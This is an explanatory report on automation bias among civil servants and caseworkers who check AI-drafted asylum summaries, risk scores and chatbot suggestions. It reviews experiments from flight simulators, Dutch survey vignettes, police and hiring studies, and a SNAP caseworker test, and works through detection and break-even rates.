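# Automation bias among civil servants who review AI-drafted summaries and decisions

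## What a civil servant checking an AI draft is asked to do

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. A person shows it by following the output despite contrary signs, or by not looking for them. Psychologists studied it in the 1990s with people at flight simulators, and health care researchers also studied it. It now matters to government because public agencies increasingly use software to score, summarise or draft cases and leave the decision to an official.

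The official is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Whether this works depends on how the official reviews the file before signing the decision and on the kind of output the software produces. Most research on officials deals with risk scores, which are numbers that software assigns to a person or a claim. Evidence on language models, which generate text in response to text, dates mainly from 2025 and 2026.

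### One asylum claim, from interview to decision

The Home Office, the United Kingdom's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written by barristers for the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, describes the process. The applicant first attends a screening interview and hands over documents. The applicant then has to explain the claim in detail at a longer interview, which the Home Office usually records and transcribes. An official known as the decision-maker then grants or refuses the claim in writing. The applicant can usually appeal a refusal to a tribunal. The decision-maker may be someone who was not at the interview and so has no memory of it to check a summary against.

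The transcript is part of the *source record*, the original case material from which a person or a program makes a summary or draft. The source record can also include an application or evidence. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Since April 2026 a language model has condensed them into short summaries for decision-makers across the asylum system. A *draft* is text that a language model writes for an official to check and use, such as one of these summaries, a report or a proposed decision.

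Suppose an applicant mentions on page 31, while answering a question about her job, that police went to her brother's flat and asked for her by name. The official has to decide whether she has a characteristic that would cause her to fear persecution and whether she does fear it, and then whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution if she goes back. The police visit bears directly on that likelihood. If the summary omits the visit, it is a *left-out fact*, a relevant fact in the source record that is missing from the summary. The official reads the summary, goes through the transcript, looks up the country information and writes a refusal that never addresses the visit.

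An official following this sequence could still notice page 31. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, 2026). Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires caseworkers to verify the AI text against the original. Both statements can be true, since an official can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the AI text. But the tool is meant to save time, and in the pilot, decision-makers who had summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than those who did not. Perhaps the summary oriented them and they read everything more quickly, or perhaps they read less. The pilot relied on officials' own logs, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

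### Four kinds of output, and what it takes to check each

A benefits agency's software might give a claim a fraud score of 82 out of 100. The official cannot look up in the file whether 82 is correct, because the score describes claims that resemble this one. To check it, the official needs to know what outcome the score predicts, what data went into it, whether those data are still right, and how often claims with such scores turn out to be fraudulent. The official also has to look in the file for circumstances that the score could not take into account. Officials can follow the score too readily, but they can also show *underreliance*, which means rejecting or ignoring machine output that is right. Another error is *selective adherence*, which means following advice mainly when it fits what the official already believes about the person or group. For example, an official might accept a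 high score for a claimant from a neighbourhood with a bad reputation but dismiss the same score for someone else.

A recommendation goes further than a score by naming an action, such as pay, refuse or investigate. Where rules settle the outcome, a recommendation is either right or wrong, and the sure way to check it is to work out the case independently and compare the results. This takes as much effort as deciding the case without a recommendation, so reviewers are tempted to check only whether the recommendation looks reasonable, even though many wrong ones do.

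An official checking a summary has to compare it with the source record to see whether the record supports each statement and whether the summary omits anything important.

A drafted decision needs all of these checks and more, because it also contains law, citations and a weighing of the evidence. The reviewer has to look up each citation. According to The Law Platform's *UK Judge Questions Home Office's Alleged AI Use After Fake Evidence Cited*, a refusal letter to a Moroccan woman relied on a country policy note dated July 2021 that a judge found did not exist. The use of AI to write the passage is only alleged, but the case shows that an error can go uncaught even when a simple search would expose it. Immigration judges face a similar job. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, some have trained on a restricted version of Microsoft's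 Copilot assistant, and barristers worry about its use in drafting asylum rulings. Even when the citations and facts are correct, the reviewer of a drafted decision still has to ask whether they would have reached the same result from the record alone.

### What the cockpit experiments found

The best-known early experiment tested a much simpler kind of checking. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had the aid, which monitored the system, announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this half that the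 aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

The session contained 100 events. The aid gave no prompt on six of them and a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

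Researchers have counted these two errors ever since. In a *commission error*, the reviewer follows machine output that is wrong. In an *omission error*, the reviewer overlooks something because the machine's output left it out. Both terms always refer to the reviewer's error. In the asylum example, the summary leaves out the police visit, and the official who never takes the visit into account commits an omission error.

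The aid nevertheless helped overall. Aided students gave 88.67 correct responses across all 100 events, and unaided students gave 83.68. By subtraction, the aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid got right. On the 12 that it got wrong, they responded correctly to fewer than six, while the unaided students responded correctly to nearly all. If those rates per event held at other levels of reliability, the aid would stop improving overall performance once it failed on roughly one event in five. That figure comes from students in a simulator and should not be applied to an asylum office, but there too a tool can raise average performance while making people much worse at the cases it gets wrong.

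Two other results count against the usual explanation that people trust machines too much. The aided students believed the aid was about 81% reliable when it was 94% reliable, yet they still followed it. The aid also didn't free up their attention, since they tracked the target no better than the unaided students and found the task just as hard.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this line of work and found that people monitor an automated system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not fix it. Caseworkers do different work from pilots, but a caseworker with a backlog faces similar competing tasks. In health care, Alberdi et al. (2009) looked at omission errors by people who use alerting systems and criticised the term "over-reliance"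 because it suggests a fault of attitude and leads managers to order more training, which does not address all the causes. It is therefore better to define automation bias by what the reviewer does with the evidence, and to leave open how the reviewer feels about the machine.

### Invented facts and left-out facts

In the simulator, the correct answer was always in view, so a student who doubted the aid could glance at a gauge. An official checking a summary has to open a long transcript, and what happens next depends on the type of error.

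If a summary contains the sentence "She returned home for a month in 2022" and the applicant never said so, the official can look for a trip, a year or a question about travel, using a word search and some reading. This takes more effort if the summary has no page references, as in the Home Office pilot, where the designers left them out to keep the tool simple.

A summary that omits the police visit reads just as smoothly as a summary of a claim in which no police visit took place. Only someone who has read the record, or who already knows the applicant's story, can notice the omission. Checking every sentence of the summary against the transcript, however carefully, will not reveal it.

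In ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an article for Singapore's civil service, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman give an example similar to a benefits case. A caseworker uses a summary to look quickly through a person's history. The summary omits that the person supports a relative with a severe chronic condition, so the caseworker presumes that the person has time and money to spare. Doshi-Velez and Glassman point out that irrelevant material in a summary is merely annoying, since the reader can disregard it. They also explain that testing in advance cannot remove the problem of omissions, because a summary should leave out most material, and which omissions matter depends on what the official needs to decide. A tool that passes a general test may therefore still omit the one fact that decides a particular claim.

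The barristers' opinion also lists research findings that language models attend too much to the beginning and end of a long text, judge relevance differently from people, and struggle with ambiguity and with what a speaker implies. A model is therefore more likely to miss an aside on page 31 of 50, especially if the applicant told it obliquely. Under the law, the official is still expected to catch it. The opinion quotes Lord Justice Sedley's ruling that asylum decision-makers must "take everything material into account".

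### A thousand summaries

How many flawed summaries end up in decisions depends on the tool's error rate and on the *detection rate*, the share of wrong machine outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. If *N* is the number of summaries, *e* the share with flaws and *d* the detection rate, then the number that get through is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

This example uses 1,000 summaries and two error rates. Home Office specialists rejected 9% of summaries in the pilot, and *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 22% failed their checks after the rollout. The detection rates are assumptions.

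| Flawed summaries | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (90 of 1,000) | 45 get through | 9 get through |
| 22% (220 of 1,000) | 110 get through | 22 get through |

The office with the worse tool and attentive reviewers lets 22 flawed summaries through, while the office with the better tool and middling reviewers lets through 45 and would need to catch about 76% of its errors to match the first. The detection rate matters as much as the tool's accuracy but is much harder to find. The Home Office pilot could not have measured it, because specialists removed the flawed summaries before any decision-maker saw them.

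A single detection rate can also hide the fact that a reviewer misses one type of error entirely. Suppose 60 of the 90 flawed summaries contain an invented or garbled statement and the other 30 only leave out a fact. A reviewer who checks statements against the transcript but does not otherwise read it might catch 48 of the 60 and none of the 30. The overall detection rate would be 53%, but the rate for left-out facts would be zero, and checking more statements would not raise it.

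Agencies can count the *override rate*, the share of all machine outputs, right or wrong, that officials depart from, more easily than the share of errors officials catch, but it is a poor substitute. Suppose 90 of 1,000 summaries have flaws and an official changes 45 summaries. The override rate is 4.5% whichever summaries the official changes. If all 45 had flaws, the official caught half of the errors. If the official chose them without regard to quality, about four had flaws and the other 41 were sound.

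### What would count as substantive review

*Substantive review* is done by someone who has the source record, the time, the competence and the authority to change the outcome, and who would in fact change it if the draft were wrong. An agency can formally provide most of this by giving officials access to the transcript, training them and authorizing them to decide. Giving them enough time is harder, because the agency usually bought the tool to save time.

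The final condition is about what the official would have done with a different draft, which a signature doesn't show. If 9% of summaries have flaws, a careful official and a careless one will both rightly accept and sign the other 91%. They can behave differently only on the flawed summaries, and an outsider can tell them apart there only by checking the record.

Asking officials whether they relied too heavily on an AI summary doesn't settle the question either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave experienced pilots airline-type automation problems in a simulator. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this afterwards in the data, and careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable. When pilots described their decisions,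 they also tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never been there. In the Home Office trial, the evidence against over-reliance came from interviews, in which no decision-maker felt that the summary had influenced the decision. They may have been right, but people who had relied on a summary could give the same answer in good faith.

Norris also told Parliament that the Home Office's quality checks cover whether the official considered every document submitted in support of a claim. A checker who found a full file and a reasoned letter could reasonably conclude that the official had done so. The checker would have to read the transcript to page 31 to learn that the police visit played no part in the reasoning.

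## Survey experiments with civil servants and police officers

Skitka tested students in a simulator, but studies of how officials treat machine advice have mostly used survey experiments. Each participant reads a short invented case, called a vignette, and makes a decision. The researchers vary one feature of the case at random, so any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce must come from that feature. The experiments below dealt mainly with scores and recommendations, and none asked participants to check a summary or a drafted decision.

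### Three teachers and a score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three of these experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as board members of a high school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. A table showed a personnel officer's brief written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. One evaluation was positive, one mixed and one negative. The scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the negative evaluation never had the lowest score, so participants had to choose between believing the score and believing the evaluation.

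Half of the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. All of them read that the score was 95% accurate. The researchers counted how many participants dismissed the teacher who scored 4. They took the idea from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a good record.

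The participants in the first two studies were Dutch citizens, who are plausible decision-makers because parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. Those in the third were civil servants from ministries, municipalities, provinces, water boards, defence and the police.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
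| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in any of the three experiments. The differences among citizens were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers estimated that the two citizen samples together could reliably detect a difference of about five percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller one. Civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

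Between 77% and 89% of participants in each group dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The remaining choices suggest the score had very little influence. In study 1, 11.5% of the people who saw the algorithm's score dismissed the teacher it ranked last, but 11.2% dismissed the teacher whom neither the score nor the evaluation ranked last. Among civil servants, the figures were 4.8% and 6.0%. Some of the people who chose the third teacher may have wanted a compromise, and others may have clicked without much thought. The experiments had no group that saw no score, so we don't know how many people would have dismissed the low-scoring teacher anyway.

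### What a comparison with a human expert can miss

Earlier experiments on criminal risk scores compared people who saw an algorithm's score with people who saw none, so they could not separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of getting a number from any apparent authority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore gave everyone the same number and changed only its source. They tested whether people were more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert when the same evidence contradicted the advice.

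Whether officials give an algorithm too much weight does not depend on how they treat a consultant. Suppose that 70% of an agency's officials would follow a wrong score from an algorithm, and 70% would follow the same score from a consultant. The difference between the two rates, *M* − *H*, is zero, so the test finds no automation bias even though most officials let the error through. If 40% follow the algorithm and 60% follow the consultant, the result is negative, and a reader could conclude that officials are wary of machines although four in ten still pass on the algorithm's mistake.

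This blind spot probably hid little in the Dutch studies, because participants rarely followed either source. But a low rate of following is only good if the score was wrong, and the vignette had no right answer. Participants had read that the score was 95% accurate but knew nothing about the accuracy of the personnel officer's opinion. Anyone who believed the 95% figure had a good reason to follow the score, so most participants may have relied on it too little, though those who thought a colleague's written account was better evidence than a number had a good reason to override it.

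A more direct method is to count how often people follow advice that the researchers know is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses this method with West Point cadets and members of the public, who did an identification task with advice from an AI system. When the advice on an easy item was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and members of the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. Unlike the Dutch percentages, these are error rates, although cadets are not caseworkers.

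### A Moroccan surname

In studies 2 and 3, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the name of the teacher with the score of 4. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and others saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes in the Netherlands. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent.

In study 2, 12.3% of participants (47 of 383) dismissed the low-scoring teacher when her name was El Amrani, compared with 8.6% (35 of 409) when her name was Dutch. The researchers conclude that participants showed selective adherence, meaning that they followed a bad score more readily when it fitted a stereotype. The evidence for this is weak. The difference is statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which the researchers can justify because they registered the prediction in advance, but not on the more usual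 two-sided test (p = 0.083). It also lost significance when they removed participants who had misread the task.

Among people who saw the consultants' score, the share who dismissed the teacher rose from 6.2% with a Dutch name to 12.9% with the Moroccan one. Among people who saw the algorithm's score, it rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat the effect as common to both sources because the difference between them could be chance (p = 0.147), which is reasonable with a sample this small. But study 2 is better evidence that people apply advice unevenly in general than that they apply a machine's advice unevenly. It also doesn't support another of the researchers' predictions, that a machine's apparent neutrality would help people justify acting on their prejudices and so make selective adherence worse.

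Civil servants, by contrast, dismissed the low-scoring teacher less often when her name was El Amrani (5.0%) than when it was Dutch (8.3%), whether the score came from the algorithm or the consultants.

### The childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' answers mainly to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to flag high-risk benefit applicants, with nationality as one of the criteria, and employees then checked the flagged applications by hand. The authorities wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud and made them repay as much as tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt and some broke up. A parliamentary report in December 2020 called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned in mid-January 2021, shortly before the civil servants answered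 the survey between 2 and 22 February.

The scandal is a case of failed human review. According to the Dutch data protection authority, both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. This finding does not show whether the officials deferred to the algorithm or held the same prejudices independently, since either would have produced the same decisions.

There is some evidence that the scandal influenced the survey. When the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, 33% of the civil servants named the scandal, and many added criticism. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

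But the researchers could not test this explanation with this design, because all the civil servants answered after the scandal, there was no earlier survey of civil servants for comparison, and the researchers could not randomly assign who heard about it. People who had followed the news about algorithms may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. The gap among the 498 is still in the same direction as in the full sample, and any gap is harder to detect in a smaller group. Also, the low score in study 3 always went to the teacher with the best evaluation, whereas in study 2 it sometimes went to the teacher with the mixed one.

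Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider two other explanations for the missing selective adherence. Civil servants may have learned in training to set prejudice aside, or they may have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey from a panel with links to the government. The researchers find the scandal more plausible, but the results fit all three explanations. The difference matters to agencies because caution that comes from a scandal may fade as people forget it, while the effect of training could last longer. If respondents were only trying to look unprejudiced, their answers are weak evidence of how they decide real cases.

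### Police officers and their own judgment

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), gave Dutch police officers a task closer to their daily work. Officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each crime they chose between two locations for cutting off the suspects' escape. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. Four local departments passed the invitation to about 400 officers, and 124 of them completed at least one case, which gave 294 observations.

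The experiment randomly varied whether the recommendation agreed with officers' usual judgment and whether the system gave a reason, such as that robbers often flee by the motorway. The combinations produced four groups. In interviews beforehand, officers had said that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by motorway, so in that case the location near the motorway counted as matching their judgment.

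Officers rated how far they trusted the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation conflicted with officers' judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Recommendation matched officers' judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgment than when it conflicted with it (p = 0.003). Explanations made no significant difference (p = 0.328), though a small effect might have shown up in a larger sample. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

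The article's conclusion that officers "trust and follow" advice that fits their judgment combines two separate findings. The experiment shows that officers trust advice more when it matches their judgment. The link between trust and following is a modest correlation, with each extra point on the trust scale associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice. Since a mismatch lowered trust by only about 0.4 points, its effect through trust alone would be small, reducing an officer's likelihood of following the advice from 50% to about 48%. A mismatch may also affect following directly, but the published analysis links following to trust, not to the match. The researchers also had a group of officers choose a location without any recommendation, which could have shown whether the system's advice changed anyone's mind, but they left this group out because it did not bear on their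 hypotheses.

Selten and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports what one already thinks. It resembles selective adherence, except that the officers' beliefs were about escape routes rather than a person or group. It is not necessarily an error, since an experienced officer has some reason to doubt a system that recommends an unlikely location. But Selten and colleagues warn that officers will fail to correct a system that shares their mistakes, and will resist a better system in the cases where it could correct them.

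### A discriminatory system and a fair one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would hold back from following an AI system's recommendations when they knew that it discriminated. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were not public officials, but their task resembled the choice between applicants that many officials make.

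The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train models to predict performance, including "generic" models that took gender and nationality into account and "fair" models that did not. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The instructions warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

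Participants given the generic model followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary for the public, leads with this result and does not mention how little people followed either model. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Most would have earned more by following the advice every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

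The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. The fair model removed this tendency, while those who used the generic model favoured men and also chose against Italians. An office could therefore have a high override rate and still let a biased system affect its decisions, because small shifts in the same direction add up over many cases.

In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants' stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, influenced their choices by about the same amount whether they had the fair model, the generic model or no model. This supports a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. It also agrees with the Dutch finding that selective adherence was no worse for a machine's score than for a human's. In follow-up interviews and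 workshops, 13 of the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

### Later tests, and the missing ones with language models

The closest later test with people from public institutions is a US study, *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,019 people in October and November 2022. About 29% had worked in law enforcement, 42% were lawyers or law students and 31% were paralegals, with some people in more than one group, so many were not officials.

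In one experiment, participants read profiles of real defendants from Florida and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw an estimate from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like themselves, and could revise their own. The researchers calculated the weight that a participant gave to the advice:

weight = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

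Someone who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and moves to 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In 79% of cases the weight was below 0.5, so people's final estimates were usually closer to their own first estimate than to the advice. They gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's.

Two other experiments gave different rankings. Participants were as willing to issue a search warrant on a facial recognition match as on an eyewitness's identification, and more willing than on an anonymous informant's. When they chose a prison sentence, they stayed closer to the advice of a probation officer or a prosecutor than to an algorithm's, and they treated the algorithm's advice much like a judge's. Another weakness of measuring automation bias as *M* − *H* is therefore that the same professionals appear biased towards machines,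 biased against them or neutral, depending on which human the researchers choose for the comparison.

Kennedy and colleagues also found that what people said about algorithms often did not match what they did. One participant wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" and then changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite mismatch, in one of the few experiments to compare advice from a language model with advice from a person. Participants, who were not officials, decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups.

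No one appears to have replicated the Dutch design with advice from a language model. Choi, Jo and Schnell (2026), in *Value alignment in the public sector*, have registered a trial, also using vignettes, on whether officials who deal directly with the public are willing to rely on AI, but the registration gives no results. In the Dutch studies, officials seldom followed the advice, but that advice was only a number beside a teacher's name. Officials may find a language model's advice harder to override because it can supply reasons, cite the file and write in the style of a colleague.

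### What a single vignette leaves out

The Dutch participants had never used the teacher score before and made only one decision with it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that it is too soon to rule out automation bias among officials, because deference may grow as people gain experience with systems that usually work. The best evidence of automation bias comes from aviation and health care, where people use reliable automation every day. An official who checks 200 scores and finds them all correct learns that checking changes nothing. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for research on repeated use, as do Selten and colleagues.

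As in the simulator, participants could easily see the contrary evidence, because the negative evaluation was in the same table as the score. They could make a commission error by following the score, but not an omission error, because they had nothing to search for. Someone who readily overrides a score under those conditions may still miss the police visit mentioned on page 31 of an asylum transcript.

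Finally, participants faced no consequences for overriding the score, and no teacher lost her job. It is hard to say whether real consequences would increase or reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people earn more by finishing tasks quickly. Officials who care about the outcome might therefore review more carefully than people who answer surveys.

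Surveys may, however, understate automation bias, because rejecting a score takes less effort in a survey than in an office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Rejecting a score takes one click in a survey but may require a written justification in an office. An official who wrongly rejects a fraud score may also have to explain the decision to a manager, while a colleague who followed a wrong score can cite it as the reason.

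## Experiments in which the right answer was known

The Dutch school vignette had no right answer, so it could not show how often participants were mistaken. In two experiments from 2026, people did work similar to an official's with advice from language models, and the researchers had independently established the right answers. In one, caseworkers answered questions about food stamps with the help of scripted chatbot suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. In the other, law students checked court files with an AI assistant whose mistakes were not scripted.

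### Forty-five questions about food stamps

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) is the US food stamp scheme. Its eligibility rules are complicated, and many people ask a caseworker at a nonprofit organisation for help before they apply. These caseworkers advise clients on a dozen or more programmes. Government eligibility workers, who have more training on SNAP, decide whether to grant the benefit.

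For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) built a bank of 770 multiple-choice questions for caseworkers. A language model wrote the questions from federal data on the errors that SNAP agencies make. People who had audited SNAP cases for two states then corrected the wording and settled the answers, with two auditors confirming each answer. One question asks whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, and a card above it gives the client's age, disability status and employment. The deduction is valid for an older client on federal retirement or disability benefits, but not for a younger adult without a disability.

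Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers took a test of 45 of these questions. The researchers recruited them through nonprofits in Los Angeles and asked them not to use Google, chatbots or other help. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, and the other 94 also saw a chatbot suggestion beside each one. The researchers had generated the suggestions in advance with language models. For each question, they had picked the most helpful correct suggestion and, where they had one, the most plausible wrong one. This let them control the chatbot's accuracy, which they set at ten levels from 53% to 100%.

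| Chatbot's accuracy | Wrong suggestions out of 45 | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 31 | 49.0% |
| 53–73% | 12 to 21 | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 3 to 9 | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 0 to 2 | 51 | 76.3% |

The control group got half the questions right, well above the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. The questions were meant to be difficult, and caseworkers said that only about half of them resembled their daily work. The worst chatbots raised scores by 8 percentage points and the best by 27.

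Chen, Esposito and colleagues put the improvement at 40% in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, an account of the same experiment from Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired it. The 40% must be relative to the control group's score, because the average gain was 21 points. That figure also depends on the researchers having given more than half of the 94 caseworkers a nearly perfect chatbot. Nava's real chatbot answered 85% of the test's questions correctly, and 76% without a list of options.

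### What a wrong suggestion did

The language models had produced usable wrong answers to only 35 of the questions, and most of those 35 were hard. On these questions, Gosciak and colleagues compared caseworkers who saw no suggestion, a correct suggestion or an incorrect one.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
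| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

The last column is in effect a detection rate for wrong suggestions. Across all 35 questions, when the suggestion was wrong, caseworkers gave the right answer less than one time in five.

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions. Working alone, 75% of caseworkers answered an easy question correctly, but only about 30% did after seeing a wrong suggestion. So at least 45 in every 100 made a commission error on a question they would otherwise have got right. On hard questions, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by only 9 points, because few caseworkers knew the answer anyway. An agency that looked only at detection rates would miss this, because caseworkers also caught the most wrong suggestions on easy questions.

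Four questions in each test, like the one about medical travel, had answers that depended on the client's card. Caseworkers got 33% of these right on their own, 68% with a right suggestion and 7% with a wrong one. Four questions are too few to prove much, but they most resemble checking a draft against a file, because the same answer could be right for one client and wrong for another.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers lacked the confidence to overrule the chatbot even when they knew it was wrong. Years of experience were only weakly related to scores.

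### How accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps

These figures make it possible to work out when advice starts to do more good than harm. Let *C* be the caseworkers' score with no suggestion, *R* their score with a right suggestion and *W* their score with a wrong one. If the chatbot is right on a share *a* of the questions, the average score with the chatbot is

*a* × *R* + (1 − *a*) × *W*.

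The chatbot breaks even when this equals *C*, which happens at

*a* = (*C* − *W*) ÷ (*R* − *W*).

This is (75.0 − 29.7) ÷ (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81%, for easy questions, about 56% for medium questions and about 17% for hard questions.

If a chatbot were right 80% of the time on each kind of question, the accuracy of caseworkers who used it would rise from 22% to 57% on hard questions and from 54% to 68% on medium ones, but fall slightly on easy ones, from 75% to 74%. The tool would look very successful on average but would not help with the questions that caseworkers can already answer. The break-even point for easy questions is close to the one in Skitka's flight simulator, another task that people could do well without help.

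The calculation assumes that caseworkers react to a right or a wrong suggestion in the same way whatever the chatbot's overall accuracy. If they learned to distrust an inaccurate chatbot, its wrong suggestions would do less harm and its right ones less good. The experiment supports the assumption within a single session. Once Gosciak and colleagues allowed for the question's difficulty and whether the suggestion was right, the chatbot's overall accuracy had practically no effect on whether a caseworker answered correctly. Caseworkers might still learn to distrust an inaccurate chatbot over months in an office, as clients came back with refused applications.

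The whole-test scores provide a check on the formula. With equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, the formula gives a break-even chatbot accuracy of about 52%. The straight line that Gosciak and colleagues fitted to caseworkers' total scores reaches the control group's score at about 48%.

The figure for easy questions is the least certain because it comes from four questions. If unaided caseworkers had scored 70% on them instead of 75%, the break-even point would be 72%. Among the 79 participants who passed an attention check halfway through the test, the three break-even points are 86%, 55% and 16%, close to those for the full group.

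The way the researchers sorted questions also widens the differences between the three figures. They labelled questions easy or hard after the test, according to how well the control group had done, and a question needed only eight answers from that group to get a new label. Some questions probably counted as easy because the few people who answered them happened to know the answer. This makes the control group look better on easy questions than it was, and worse on hard ones.

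The 17% for hard questions is lower than the score from guessing, so almost any chatbot would help someone who has nowhere else to look. But most of the caseworkers normally used Google at least once a day, and many asked colleagues or opened a policy manual. With that help they would do better on hard questions than the control group did, so the chatbot would have to be more accurate to be worth using.

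### Right answers that caseworkers rejected

Caseworkers also lost points by rejecting good advice. Those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Caseworkers' scores rose with the chatbot's accuracy, but began to lag behind it at about 80% and hardly rose once accuracy passed 90%, a pattern Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau".

Part of the explanation is that caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. After the test, they estimated what share of the suggestions had been correct, and their estimates had almost no correlation with the true share (0.04). On average, they thought 76% of the suggestions were right and said they had used 70%.

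Self-reports of this kind can be unreliable, but the caseworkers' answers are consistent with them. How often caseworkers agreed with the chatbot did not differ significantly with its quality or between the beginning and end of the test, though they tended to agree less with the worst chatbots. The best predictor of whether someone would accept the next suggestion was how often they had accepted earlier ones. Some people mostly agreed and others often didn't, and neither group adjusted much to the chatbot's suggestions.

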